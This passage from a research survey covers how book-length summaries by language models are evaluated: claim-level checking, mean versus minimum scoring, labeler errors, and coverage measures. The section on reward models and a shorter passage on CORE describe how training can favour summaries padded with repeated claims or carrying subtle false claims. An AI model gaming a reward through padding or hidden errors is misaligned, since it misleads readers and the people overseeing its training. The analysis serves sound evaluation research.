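| Merging in a tree | 13 | 44 |

To find where the tree went wrong, the team also measured how much of the reference summary's content appeared in the intermediate and final summaries. The best intermediate summary contained much more of it than the final summary did, and more than the summary written from the full text. Longer texts have an advantage on this measure, but the team found no clear relation between length and score. The later steps lost important material that the early steps had captured. With each round of merging, the summaries became more abstract and often dropped names and numbers.

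This is the most direct evidence that losses accumulate, though it may not fully apply to books. The 62 collections were artificial, and each came with a question for the summary to answer, which makes it easier to retrieve the right documents. A novel has no such question, and its chapters depend on one another more than news articles do.

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result for summarisation. With texts of 128,000 tokens, their models generally did better when they split the text than when they read it in one pass, and pieces of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens worked best for the larger Llama and Qwen models. They attribute this to models getting confused by long inputs. If the loss from reading everything at once grows faster than in proportion to length, while the loss for each short piece stays within a fixed limit, splitting must do better once the text is long enough, though how long depends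 on the model. They also scored the summaries with ROUGE, and a missing theme would hardly lower a ROUGE score.

These experiments used models from 2024. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 150 novels averaging 147,000 tokens. All nine of their models could take in more than 500,000 tokens. The team used another model to match each sentence in the models' summaries, and in Wikipedia's plot summaries, with the chapters it described.

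By this measure, the best models leave out little. Averaged over prompts with and without the full text, GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of chapters, compared with 22% for the human summaries. But GPT 5.4 gave more weight to endings. On a scale where zero means an even balance and negative numbers mean more attention to later chapters, the human summaries averaged −0.06, while GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged −0.19. Across all the models, the average was about −0.02 when the prompt gave only the title and author, and −0.18 when it included the full text. Including the full text therefore made the balance less like that of the human summaries. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' labelers had complained that the model in their study focused too much on earlier material.

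Small differences mean little because Wikipedia's editors do not define the correct emphasis and the automatic matching made mistakes. The results still suggest that reading the whole text is not enough to decide which parts deserve space. In a small test of one open model, Hicke and colleagues also measured attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each part of its input as it writes. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the summary sentence being written described the chapter with the most attention about 90% of the time. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, it did so about 30% of the time.

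*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models summarise famous books better from the full text than from memory. For each of 25 classics, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries from the full text and five from the title and author alone. A model acting as judge then compared each model's 25 possible pairs per book for completeness. A score of −25 means that the full-text summary always won, and 25 means that the summary from memory always won.

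Summaries written from the full text won for most books, often with scores below −20. But for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, some combinations of writer and judge gave summaries written from memory scores above 20, and those summaries also won in most tests of *Ulysses*. For *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, summaries from memory won by 19 to 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries but lost when GPT-4.1 did. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, even though it had not reached its output limit.

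A model that reads the whole book at once can still write a less complete summary than it could from memory, perhaps because its training data included many good accounts of the plot. It would have no such accounts of a new report or an unpublished novel, and it would still have the same weakness in reading.

### Who reads the book when the model can

Long context windows remove the losses that merging causes in a summary, and they remove the main obstacle to the arrangement that Wu and colleagues wanted. Labelers could quickly follow the original instruction to judge a summary only against the model's direct input because that input was short. If the model receives a whole novel, a step judgment becomes a judgment of the whole, and the first premise becomes much harder to satisfy because a labeler needs about 12 hours to read the input.

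Fu and colleagues avoided this cost by showing their judges only the two summaries. These judges could tell which summary contained more, but not whether the extra material was true to the book, so they might have counted an invented episode as completeness. The researchers read samples for four of the unusual books and generally agreed with the judges. But when GPT-4.1 and Gemini judged the same summaries, GPT-4.1 was more favourable to those written from memory.

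*LongNovel* (2026) provides a test for judges that do receive the source. It contains 600 test summaries of texts about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and half of the summaries include false content, such as a wrong cause or an invented event. Because each summary covers several consecutive chapters, finding the error often means connecting distant parts of the text. Two people who checked 204 of the summaries agreed closely on which were false, with an agreement score of 0.902. However, they saw a true and a false version side by side, while someone judging a new summary has no corrected copy to compare it with.

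AI judges have become better at reading long texts. In 2025, Tang and colleagues found that judges became unreliable after a few thousand tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters did almost as well on long texts as models with 70 billion, so increasing size alone did not solve the problem. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 chose the better response about 81% of the time at every length tested, up to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small judge, did about as well as the larger ones at 4,000 tokens, with 78%, but fell to 44% at 64,000. Only nine examples were that long.

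Length no longer seems to be what limits the strongest models as judges, at least up to 64,000 tokens. But that is less than half the average novel in Hicke and colleagues' collection, and 81% accuracy still means about one mistake in five. The benchmark also covers several tasks besides summarisation, for which its answers come from ROUGE-L scores. A model could now judge a summary with the whole book in its input, as Wu and colleagues had hoped labelers might, but these tests do not show whether it would notice a missing clue or a theme made of forty small slights.

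## How judgments of single claims add up to a verdict on a summary

Labelers check each claim against the original text, so an early mistake, such as a false marriage proposal in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, cannot become the standard for judging later summaries. But a long summary contains dozens of claims, and someone has to combine the judgments of them into a single verdict.

### Judging the whole summary or each clause

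Researchers who had people evaluate long summaries used to ask for one judgment of the whole summary. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 44 papers that reported such evaluations and found that 37 asked for a single judgment, while only six split the summaries into smaller units.

Krishna's team compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. People wrote some of the summaries, and models wrote the rest. For the stories, the team reused ratings from 1 to 100 that Wang and colleagues had collected from three labelers per summary. For the papers, three labelers rated each summary on a five-point scale. The team then split every summary into clauses, because whole sentences often contained several facts, and three labelers judged whether the source supported each clause. A summary's score was the share of its clauses that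 labelers judged to be supported.

The table gives the typical spread (standard deviation) between labelers' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. For the last row, the team stopped the models from copying six-word runs from the paper.

| Source text | Rating the whole summary | Judging each clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

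Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so the clause scores seem to measure much the same thing with less noise. They also show where the errors are.

Some of the narrowing comes from averaging over many clauses. A story summary of 227 words might have about 25 clauses. If a labeler misjudged each one independently 10% of the time, most of the mistakes would cancel out, and the score would typically be off by about 6 points. A small spread therefore doesn't mean that the individual judgments are reliable, and mistakes that all the labelers share don't show up in it.

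A summary can score high for faithfulness without being good. Before the team limited copying, one model scored higher than the papers' own abstracts. It had copied 87% of its word pairs from the source, compared with 54% for the abstracts.

Labelers still need to read the source when they judge a summary clause by clause. Krishna and colleagues tried highlighting the source sentences most likely to support each clause. In a test with 50 clauses they had made false and 50 they had left unchanged, labelers were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them. The highlights saved time on the first few clauses of a summary but not overall. Almost all the labelers they asked said they needed to read the entire document first. Without highlights, the typical clause took about 41 seconds to judge, so 25 clauses would take about 17 minutes, far less than it takes to read a book.

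### The mean and the minimum

Write 1 for a claim that the source supports and 0 for one that it does not. For n claims, there are two obvious ways to combine the results:

mean = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

minimum = the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

Krishna and colleagues used the mean of the scores for a summary's claims. The minimum matches the usual definition of a faithful summary, because it equals 1 only if the source supports every claim. If one claim in 20 is unsupported, the mean is 0.95 and the minimum is 0.

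The two also respond differently to length. Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true. The mean will be about 0.95 for a summary of any length, but the chance that every claim is true falls quickly:

| Number of claims | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If errors were independent, each claim in a 20-claim summary would need a 99.7% chance of being true for the whole summary to have a 95% chance of being true. Small gains in average accuracy can therefore matter a lot. Under the same assumption, the rise from 90% to 98% faithful sentences in Song and colleagues' project would increase the chance of an error-free ten-sentence summary from 35% to 82%.

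Neither formula accounts for how much a claim matters. A 20-claim summary of *In an Instant* that names the wrong girl as the ghost would get the same mean, and the same minimum of 0, as one that gets the colour of the camper wrong. One solution is to give important claims more weight. If the ghost's identity counted ten times as much as any other claim, getting it wrong would lower the mean to 19/29, or about 0.66. Krishna and colleagues suggest looking into weights but point out that importance varies between fields and depends on what the reader wants.

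A model can also raise the mean by padding. If two of a summary's ten claims are false, its mean is 0.80. Repeating one of the true claims ten more times raises it to 0.90. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text about well-known people could score over 80% on a measure of this kind. To counter this, they discard claims that would be true of almost anyone in the category, such as "is a person". Where one claim implies another, they keep only one, favouring the more informative. This reduces the gain from padding, but a claim can be informative without being important to the story.

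Padding doesn't improve the minimum, but saying very little does. A summary consisting of one safe sentence scores 1 under either rule.

### Checking only some of the claims

Judging every clause takes time, so Krishna and colleagues tested having labelers judge only a random half of each summary. These scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89 (95% range 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between labelers grew by 30% to 40%.

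Each of the three labelers judged a different random half of the clauses, so on average seven-eighths of the clauses still got at least one judgment. The team had found that this worked better than giving all three the same half.

Sampling also estimates the mean much better than the minimum. If we check ten random claims from the summary with one false claim in 20, the estimated mean will be either 0.90 or 1.00, which is only 0.05 from the true value. But half the time the sample will miss the false claim, and the summary will appear entirely faithful. The sample would miss every false claim 24% of the time if there were two, and less than 2% of the time if there were five.

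Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may fail for summaries with very few errors, though they add that the systems of the time made many. Partial checking becomes less useful as models make fewer errors.

### Errors that labelers agree to pass

Labelers can agree closely and still miss the same errors. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most of them less than a page long, and had models write three summaries of each. They then looked for errors in three ways:

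- Three hired labelers judged every sentence. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict. They had all agreed at first on only 46% of the summaries.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other hired labelers considered its list before judging the summary.

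The labelers who worked sentence by sentence had an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers would normally treat such labels as correct. But when the team merged the errors found by all three methods, after removing mistaken ones from the third, the number of summaries counted as faithful fell from 61 to 36 out of 96.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Found by this method alone | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged (of 36) |
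|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Researchers' discussion | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| People with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The zeros mean little because the team accepted every error that the first two methods found. The third method had a high count, but GPT-4's suggestions sometimes led people to report errors that weren't there. Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several methods, with sentence or claim judgments where false alarms would be harmful and model suggestions where missing an error would be harmful.

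The errors that people missed tended to be in details or small shifts in meaning. One summary said that a man turned the heroine down and called her a "Karen", but in the story the man's husband calls her that. Only the labelers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions caught the mistake. Subbiah and colleagues also found that newer models' errors were more often hard to spot.

Approval rates also depend on who does the labeling. In an earlier trial with whole summaries, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk approved 97%, freelancers hired through Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%.

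GPT-4 also found more unfaithful summaries when it judged one claim at a time, as in FABLES, a study of book summaries. When asked about whole summaries, it found 21 of the 60 unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged seven faithful ones. When it judged claim by claim, it found 35, as many as the sentence-by-sentence labelers did, but it wrongly flagged ten, which was more than they did.

Splitting a summary into claims makes errors easier to find, but labelers may still miss some. The merged list may be incomplete even though these labelers had to search less than a page of text.

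### Averaging errors or overlooking them

People who give a single verdict on a whole summary may approve it if it is mostly right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this on four public collections of texts, where each text has one label, faithful or not. Five open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged every sentence separately. The researchers combined those judgments by taking either the mean or the minimum, and checked which correlated better with the labels.

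If people followed the definition and the models never erred, the minimum would match the labels perfectly. For summaries of M sentences, each true with probability p, the mean would have a correlation of

√( M·p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)) )

For three sentences with p = 0.9, this is 0.95. So if the mean does at least as well as the minimum, that suggests the labels don't follow the strict rule.

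Model errors complicate the test. One false alarm in a three-sentence summary lowers the mean by a third but takes the minimum from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often the models could err on each collection before this effect alone might favour the mean. After checking 25 texts from each collection by hand, they estimated that the models had misjudged between 10% and 29% of sentences, which was below the limit for every collection.

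The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, generally the most accurate judge, followed by results for all five.

| Collection | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Approved texts flagged by all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% |
| DiverSumm (reports, papers, news and meetings) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% |
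| HaluEval (news) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% |

Each text in the last column is labeled "faithful" but contains at least one sentence that every model rejected. Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 of these texts per collection and judged the rejected sentence unfaithful in 10 of 13 cases for AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 for AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 for DiverSumm and 24 of 27 for HaluEval. They reviewed the sentences themselves and labeled only those the models had rejected, so they may have leaned towards agreeing with the models. Even so, some texts labeled "faithful" clearly contain real errors.

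The evidence that people *average* their judgments of single claims is weaker. The two collections with the clearest results are the least informative about how people judge summaries. HaluEval's labels are not human verdicts, because its creators assumed that 10,000 published summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write 10,000 false ones. Many of the published summaries contain leftovers from web pages, such as links to other articles.

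In AggreFact-Other, the researchers could not judge 54% of the sentences they checked by hand, partly because the software had split texts into fragments. For two of the five judges, an even more lenient rule, which passes a text if the source supports any one of its sentences, matched the labels better than the mean did. People seem unlikely to judge summaries that way, so something other than averaging probably affected the results.

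On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the differences were too small to show much. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues where 60% of the AggreFact-CNN labels came from averaging, the mean led the minimum by only 0.03. The small gaps are therefore compatible with a lot of averaging, but are not evidence of it. The AggreFact-CNN test also required the models to misjudge fewer than 17.5% of sentences. Their estimated error rates were between 12% and 16%, but so few texts were checked that every model's margin of error extended past the limit.

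Some of the labels also began as judgments of single words or sentences, which the collections' creators combined into one label per summary using the strict rule. No labeler had to form an overall impression of those summaries, so if one contains errors but is labeled "faithful", someone probably overlooked the errors.

Labelers who overlook errors can seem to be averaging over them. Suppose labelers follow the strict rule of rejecting any summary with an error, but notice each error only half the time. They will approve 50% of summaries with one error, 25% of those with two and about 13% of those with three. Because approval falls gradually as errors accumulate, it may follow the mean of the claim judgments more closely than the minimum, even though no labeler knowingly excused an error.

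Clearer instructions might stop people from averaging, but people who overlook errors need help finding them. The labelers in *STORYSUMM* judged one sentence at a time, so they had little to average, and they still missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. This suggests that overlooking errors is at least a large part of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test within sentences, splitting each of about 10,000 sentences that people had labeled individually into about five smaller claims. The mean again did better than the minimum for all five models on both collections. When they checked 20 approved sentences containing a claim that every model had rejected, they confirmed an error in nine. One sentence said that a resolution had passed with unanimous support, when the source said only that "the ayes have it". Another said that a city would provide a plot of land for housing,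 although officials had only recommended approving the terms. Readers could easily miss either error. But the check did not confirm errors in the other 11 sentences, so mistakes by the models may explain part of the result.

Larger models also make mistakes when judging claims. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four of them, including GPT-4o, to list the errors in short news summaries. The best had an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The models often reported a missing detail as an error, even though they were told to check only what the summary said. They also tended to accept statements that were true but not in the source.

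To build this test, Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that earlier labelers had approved. They used a model to flag possible errors, then decided for themselves which were real. They found errors in 128 of the summaries and discarded another 88 because they couldn't decide, which left 284. So at least a quarter of the approved summaries contained errors, even though the summaries were short.

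People can also be too strict. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had models look for wrong labels in four collections and then settled the disputed cases themselves. In the summarisation collection, 16.9% of the labels they sampled were wrong. Only about 11% of that collection's original labels were "faithful", so many of the mistakes must have been faithful summaries that people had rejected. In another collection, the statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016 had been rejected, although the source said she was.

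### Claims that people can reasonably dispute

Both the mean and the minimum treat each claim as either supported by the source or not. But whether a claim is supported is often a matter of interpretation, particularly for stories. One of the *STORYSUMM* summaries says that aliens abduct a man, while the story mentions only strange figures and a beam of light. Some readers accept this as the obvious meaning, and others object that the story never says it.

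Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, examined such disagreements in the same set of summaries. All three of their labelers agreed on 73% of model-written sentences and 76% of sentences in new summaries by graduate students. The difference was not statistically significant, so the disputes are not limited to machine summaries. The most common cause was wording that only partly matched the story. Other causes were small assumptions, skipped steps in a chain of events, and statements that made explicit what the author had only implied.

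Taking the minimum of the sentence scores makes a summary's score very sensitive to disagreements between annotators. The summaries average about six sentences. If each sentence independently has a 73% chance of unanimous agreement, only about 15% of summaries will contain no disputed sentence. For many of the rest, the verdict depends on which annotators the researchers hired. If the score is the mean instead, one disputed sentence in a six-sentence summary changes it by at most 0.17.

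*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports a similar problem in other kinds of fact-checking data. It flags 344 of 1,749 examples as likely to be ambiguous or wrongly labeled. After a manual check, it classes 159 of those as ambiguous and keeps them in a separate set instead of forcing a label on them.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest rewriting claims to remove ambiguities. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword sentences, for example by replacing "aliens" with the story's own description. Among the sentences it changed, unanimous agreement rose from 36% to 57%, and the share that most labelers considered faithful rose from 20% to 89%. How much a sentence has to change also gives some idea of how serious the problem was, which a yes-or-no label does not.

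### What a reward model would learn from such labels

Zhang and colleagues say that models trained on labels with hidden errors "may inherit the bias", but they didn't train any models to test this. The predicted effect is therefore an inference from how reward models learn.

Suppose labelers compare two summaries of a long report. Summary A makes 20 claims, all true. Summary B makes 25, one of them false. Labelers who notice the false claim choose A, and those who don't choose B because it has more detail. If 30% notice, B wins 70% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score B about 0.85 higher than A. Reinforcement learning would then make summaries like B, with their false claims, more probable.

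Labelers who noticed the error but forgave it would have the same effect. If most labelers noticed the error and objected to it, A would win and the reward model would learn to penalise such errors, so training would discourage obvious errors more than subtle ones.

Researchers can instead reward the claim judgments directly, but to give the whole summary a single score they still have to choose how to combine them. If the score is the minimum across claims, almost no 100-claim summary would earn any reward when each claim has a 95% chance of being accurate, so the policy would have little to learn from. The mean gives some credit for every correction, but it also rewards padding. Giving each claim its own reward avoids the need for a single score.

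Even if every claim is judged correctly, the verdict can miss an error that comes from combining true claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley in which Wikipedia supports every statement. Some statements are about a Dick Hanley in American football and others about a swimmer of the same name. The mean and the minimum of the claim scores are both 1, but the paragraph presents the two men as one person.

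## Omission, emphasis, coherence and theme

A summary can mislead with true claims even when it doesn't run two people together. In the invented novel about the mill, Tomas confesses in a letter that he burned the mill down, his sister Ines burns the letter, and their sister Ruth eventually finds out and leaves. Someone might summarise it like this:

> The family mill burns down. Ruth and Ines have resented each other for years. Ines finds a letter about the fire and destroys it. Ruth leaves.

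Every sentence is true, so the mean and the minimum of the claim scores are both 1. But most readers would suspect Ruth of starting the fire. Adding "In the letter, Tomas confesses" would correct that impression, but checking the four sentences one at a time would give no reason to add it.

The mean and the minimum depend only on the scores of the claims in the summary. Shuffling the sentences leaves both unchanged, and so does replacing one true claim with any other true claim. If the summary described the kitchen clock instead of Ruth's departure, it would still score 1. Such scores therefore cannot reflect what a summary leaves out, how much space it gives each event, whether its events follow from one another, or whether it conveys what the book is about.

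### Readers who already knew the books

Someone who has read the whole book can judge these things, but reading it takes a long time. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens and came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned about them in training. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The annotators judged each claim, quoted evidence from the book where they could, and commented on each summary as a whole. They spent about 11 hours judging the five summaries of each book and were paid $200 per book, or $5,200 in total.

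The table shows the percentage of claims that annotators rated faithful and the percentage of summaries they criticised for leaving out important information or getting the order of events wrong.

| Model | Faithful claims | Omissions | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9 | 52.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 65.4 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6 | 80.8 | 36.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5 | 84.6 | 50.0 |
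| Mixtral | 68.7 | 65.4 | 61.5 |

These models are long out of date, but comparing the columns is still useful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally faithful, yet annotators complained of omissions in 17 of GPT-4's 26 summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims but drew no more complaints about omissions than GPT-4. Differences of a few summaries could be due to chance, especially since the annotators wrote free-form comments instead of working through a checklist. Even so, the share of faithful claims looks like a poor guide to coverage.

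Depending on the model, 33% to 65% of summaries left out key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left a crucial character out of 23% of their summaries.

Annotators also noticed too much emphasis on endings, mainly in summaries by the two models that could read at least 100,000 tokens at a time. They found this in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Hicke and colleagues later measured the same tendency in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every sentence about an ending may be true, and the imbalance is visible only when someone compares the space given to the ending with the space given to the rest of the book.

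Some individual claims were also hard to judge without knowing the whole book. Kim's team examined 205 false claims and found that 50.2% needed indirect reasoning to refute, while the book directly contradicted 36.8%. One annotator rejected a claim that a character called Juniper admires another called Athena, because no part of the book shows it, which only someone who has read the whole book can know.

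Claims about themes caused a different difficulty. One summary included the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", and the annotator knew at once whether this was right but struggled to find a quotation to prove it. Another annotator wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". A theme can appear in a summary like any other claim, and someone who has read the book can judge it, but nobody can verify that judgment by looking up a passage.

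### Checking claims against a whole book automatically

Human checking cost $40 a summary, which Kim and colleagues considered too expensive for everyday use, so they tested models as checkers. The test used 723 claims from seven of the books, 69 of which annotators had rated unfaithful. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus, received the entire book and one claim at a time. Its F1 score for unfaithful claims was 58.2 out of 100. Together with its score for faithful claims, this implies that it found about 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 31 faithful ones. It classified roughly 92% of all claims correctly, compared with about 90% for a checker that called every claim faithful.

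GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6 with the entire book, but only 25.9 with the quotations that annotators who knew the book had chosen as evidence. Those quotations were often short and depended heavily on their context, and they were often not enough for the model to settle the claim.

Finding the relevant passage helps when there is one. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o checked sentences from answers to questions about novels. Measured against experts' labels, it was 52.9% accurate with the full text, where guessing would give 50%. A similar method reached 91.6% with only the 4,000-token passage that the question was about. This solves much of the problem for a question about one scene, but not for a question about a theme, which no single passage covers.

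Newer models handle long texts better, but checking summaries of novels was still difficult in August 2026. *LongNovel* asked models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score a summary's consistency with up to 100,000 tokens of text and explain the score, and concluded that they still found this challenging.

Low error rates on short texts can make a checker seem more reliable than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' work on averaging, the most accurate model disagreed with a human checker on 10% to 14% of sentences. A checker that misjudged 10% of both the faithful and the unfaithful claims in Kim's test would correctly flag 62 claims and wrongly flag 65, so more than half its warnings would be false. When unfaithful claims are rare, a checker has to be much more than 90% accurate before people can rely on its warnings.

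NoCha tests models on 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels. One claim in each pair is true and the other is false, and a model earns credit only if it labels both correctly. Answering "true" every time would earn nothing, and guessing would earn 25%. This makes scores easier to interpret, but each pair still tests a single point, so the test does not cover omissions or emphasis.

### What the writers noticed

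A book's author may judge its themes even better than someone who has read it. For *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues asked nine writers to judge summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories, none longer than 9,900 tokens. The writers needed 5 to 10 minutes to review the summaries of a story, while the researchers, who had to read the story first, needed 60 to 90 minutes.

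The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis (whether it interpreted the story's themes correctly). The table gives the percentage of summaries that received a 4.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 44 | 60 | 56 |
| Claude 2.1 | 39 | 30 | 59 | 43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 12 | 8 | 32 | 20 |

Most of the writers also highlighted errors in the summaries. When judging coverage, they could highlight only vague or unimportant passages, because an omission leaves nothing to highlight. In one story, the narrator desperately needs money, and Claude's summary never mentions that she is in debt because of a medical crisis. Each sentence of the summary might pass a check on its own, but a reader would misunderstand why she acts as she does.

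The summaries also often missed subtext. One narrator says "The cold settled into me", by which the writer meant that the narrator had died at the summit of a mountain. In the summary, the narrator decides to stay there.

Unreliable narrators are a particular problem for anyone checking claims by looking for supporting lines. In one story, a man says that he wants a small, normal life and that a girl he has met, who loves travelling, is just like him. GPT-4's summary said that the two share a desire for a simple life. Those lines appear to support the claim, but the rest of the story gives reasons to distrust the narrator, and nothing else in it suggests that the girl wants a simple life. All three models got lower ratings on the ten stories with unreliable narrators, though the difference was small (3.28 against 3.45 for GPT-4).

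Writers are not perfect judges of summaries of their own stories. They know what they intended, so they may fault a summary for missing a theme that no reader would have found. They may also be generous when a model finds any theme at all. Even in summaries with the top rating for analysis, the writers marked an average of 1.22 errors of interpretation.

The automatic scores of the time did not reflect most of what the writers saw. When Subbiah and colleagues applied Kim's claim-by-claim method to the summaries, all three models averaged about 0.99 out of 1, although the writers had rated GPT-4's faithfulness at 3.12 out of 4 and Llama's at only 1.92. GPT-4's ratings of the summaries correlated with the writers' at 0.46 for coverage, but only 0.21 for analysis and 0.18 for coherence. Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers did so for 27%.

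### Coherence, and gaps that readers can see

Coherence is easier to judge than coverage because the evaluator only has to read the summary. Chang and colleagues compared merged summaries of books with running summaries that a model keeps updating. Their annotators marked every confusing passage and wrote down the question it raised, and the researchers sorted the problems into eight types. The most common was a person or object mentioned without enough explanation, which led to questions such as "Who is this mysterious man?" Missing events and missing reasons were also common. The other types were sudden jumps, irrelevant details, contradictions, repetition and unclear language.

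The team then had GPT-4 do the same job. Its score for a summary, called BooookScore, is

sentences with no coherence error / all sentences

GPT-4 checks one sentence at a time for coherence problems, but it is given the whole summary. When people reviewed the marked passages, they agreed with 78% of GPT-4's marks and 80% of the human annotators', so its marks were about as reliable as a person's. Nobody measured how many problems GPT-4 or the annotators missed. By this score, merged summaries averaged 90.8 out of 100 and running summaries 82.4. Coherence can evidently be judged sentence by sentence, as long as the judge also sees the rest of the summary.

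An omission lowers this score only if it leaves something unexplained. A summary that introduces a mysterious man without identifying him loses a point, and would regain it if he were deleted. Claude 2 scored above 90 with both methods when it read 88,000 tokens at a time. Yet its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, left out the entire story of the first generation. Someone who had not read the novel would have had no reason to ask about the missing story.

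The annotators also compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries of the same book, one from each method. These are the percentages that preferred each, with the remainder undecided:

| Question | Running summary | Merged summary |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 |
| Structure | 35 | 59 |
| Logical consistency | 38 | 53 |
| Overall | 44 | 54 |

The overall preference was close to even, but the methods differed greatly in detail and structure. A reward model trained only on the overall choices would learn a slight preference for merged summaries, but might not learn that readers also wanted more detail.

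### Testing coverage at several levels

An evaluator can turn coverage into a series of small judgments by listing important facts from the source and looking for each one in the summary. This is the reverse of checking the summary's claims against the source. The difficulty is deciding which facts are important.

Deng and colleagues dealt with this by arranging the facts in trees. They divided 16 novels, most of them from 2025, into passages of about 4,000 tokens. For each passage, GPT-4o built one tree about the events and another about their meaning. The *root* of a tree is the passage's central theme, the *branches* are supporting ideas, and the *leaves* are specific details. GPT-4o then removed any facts that were unsupported, speculative or trivial, which left more than 22,000.

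For the passage in which Ines finds the letter, a tree might look like this:

- Root: Ines protects her brother.
  - Branch: Ines learns that Tomas burned down the mill.
    - Leaf: His confession is behind the kitchen clock.
  - Branch: Ines destroys the proof.
    - Leaf: She puts the letter in the stove before Ruth comes in.

GPT-4o also wrote a question for each tree. The researchers then gave models the full novel and the question, and asked for a summary that answered it. At each level they calculated

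recall = key facts in the summary / all key facts at that level

A summary that mentioned the root, both branches and one of the two leaves would have a recall of 1 for the root, 1 for the branches and 0.5 for the leaves. The table gives the range for six models from 2024.

| Level | Trees about meaning | Trees about events |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.76–0.90 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Branch | 0.43–0.54 | 0.43–0.64 |
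| Leaf | 0.11–0.27 | 0.15–0.38 |

A single recall score would have hidden the difference between these levels. A short summary should leave out most of the leaves, so low recall there is not a fault in itself, but a missing root is much more serious. Recall of the leaves was also up to 0.10 lower for questions about the middle of a book than for questions about the beginning or end, although a detail's position is not a good reason to drop it. Longer answers did not have noticeably higher recall.

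Each tree covers only one passage, with that passage's theme as its root, and a novel of 100,000 tokens has about 25 passages. In the invented novel, the forty slights between Ines and Ruth would be leaves in many trees, and resentment might not be the root of any of them. The questions also direct the model to a particular passage, so good recall does not show that it would include that material in a general summary. Someone could build another tree on top of the roots, but would then have to decide which roots mattered to the book.

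Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) use similar levels to test how a summary divides its space in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*. They ask a model for summaries of increasing length, then have another model answer multiple-choice questions from each summary alone. Some questions cover the main points and others cover details. The loss at each level is the number of questions that the summary does not help answer. An ideal short summary would have a low loss on the main points, and extra length would then reduce the loss on details.

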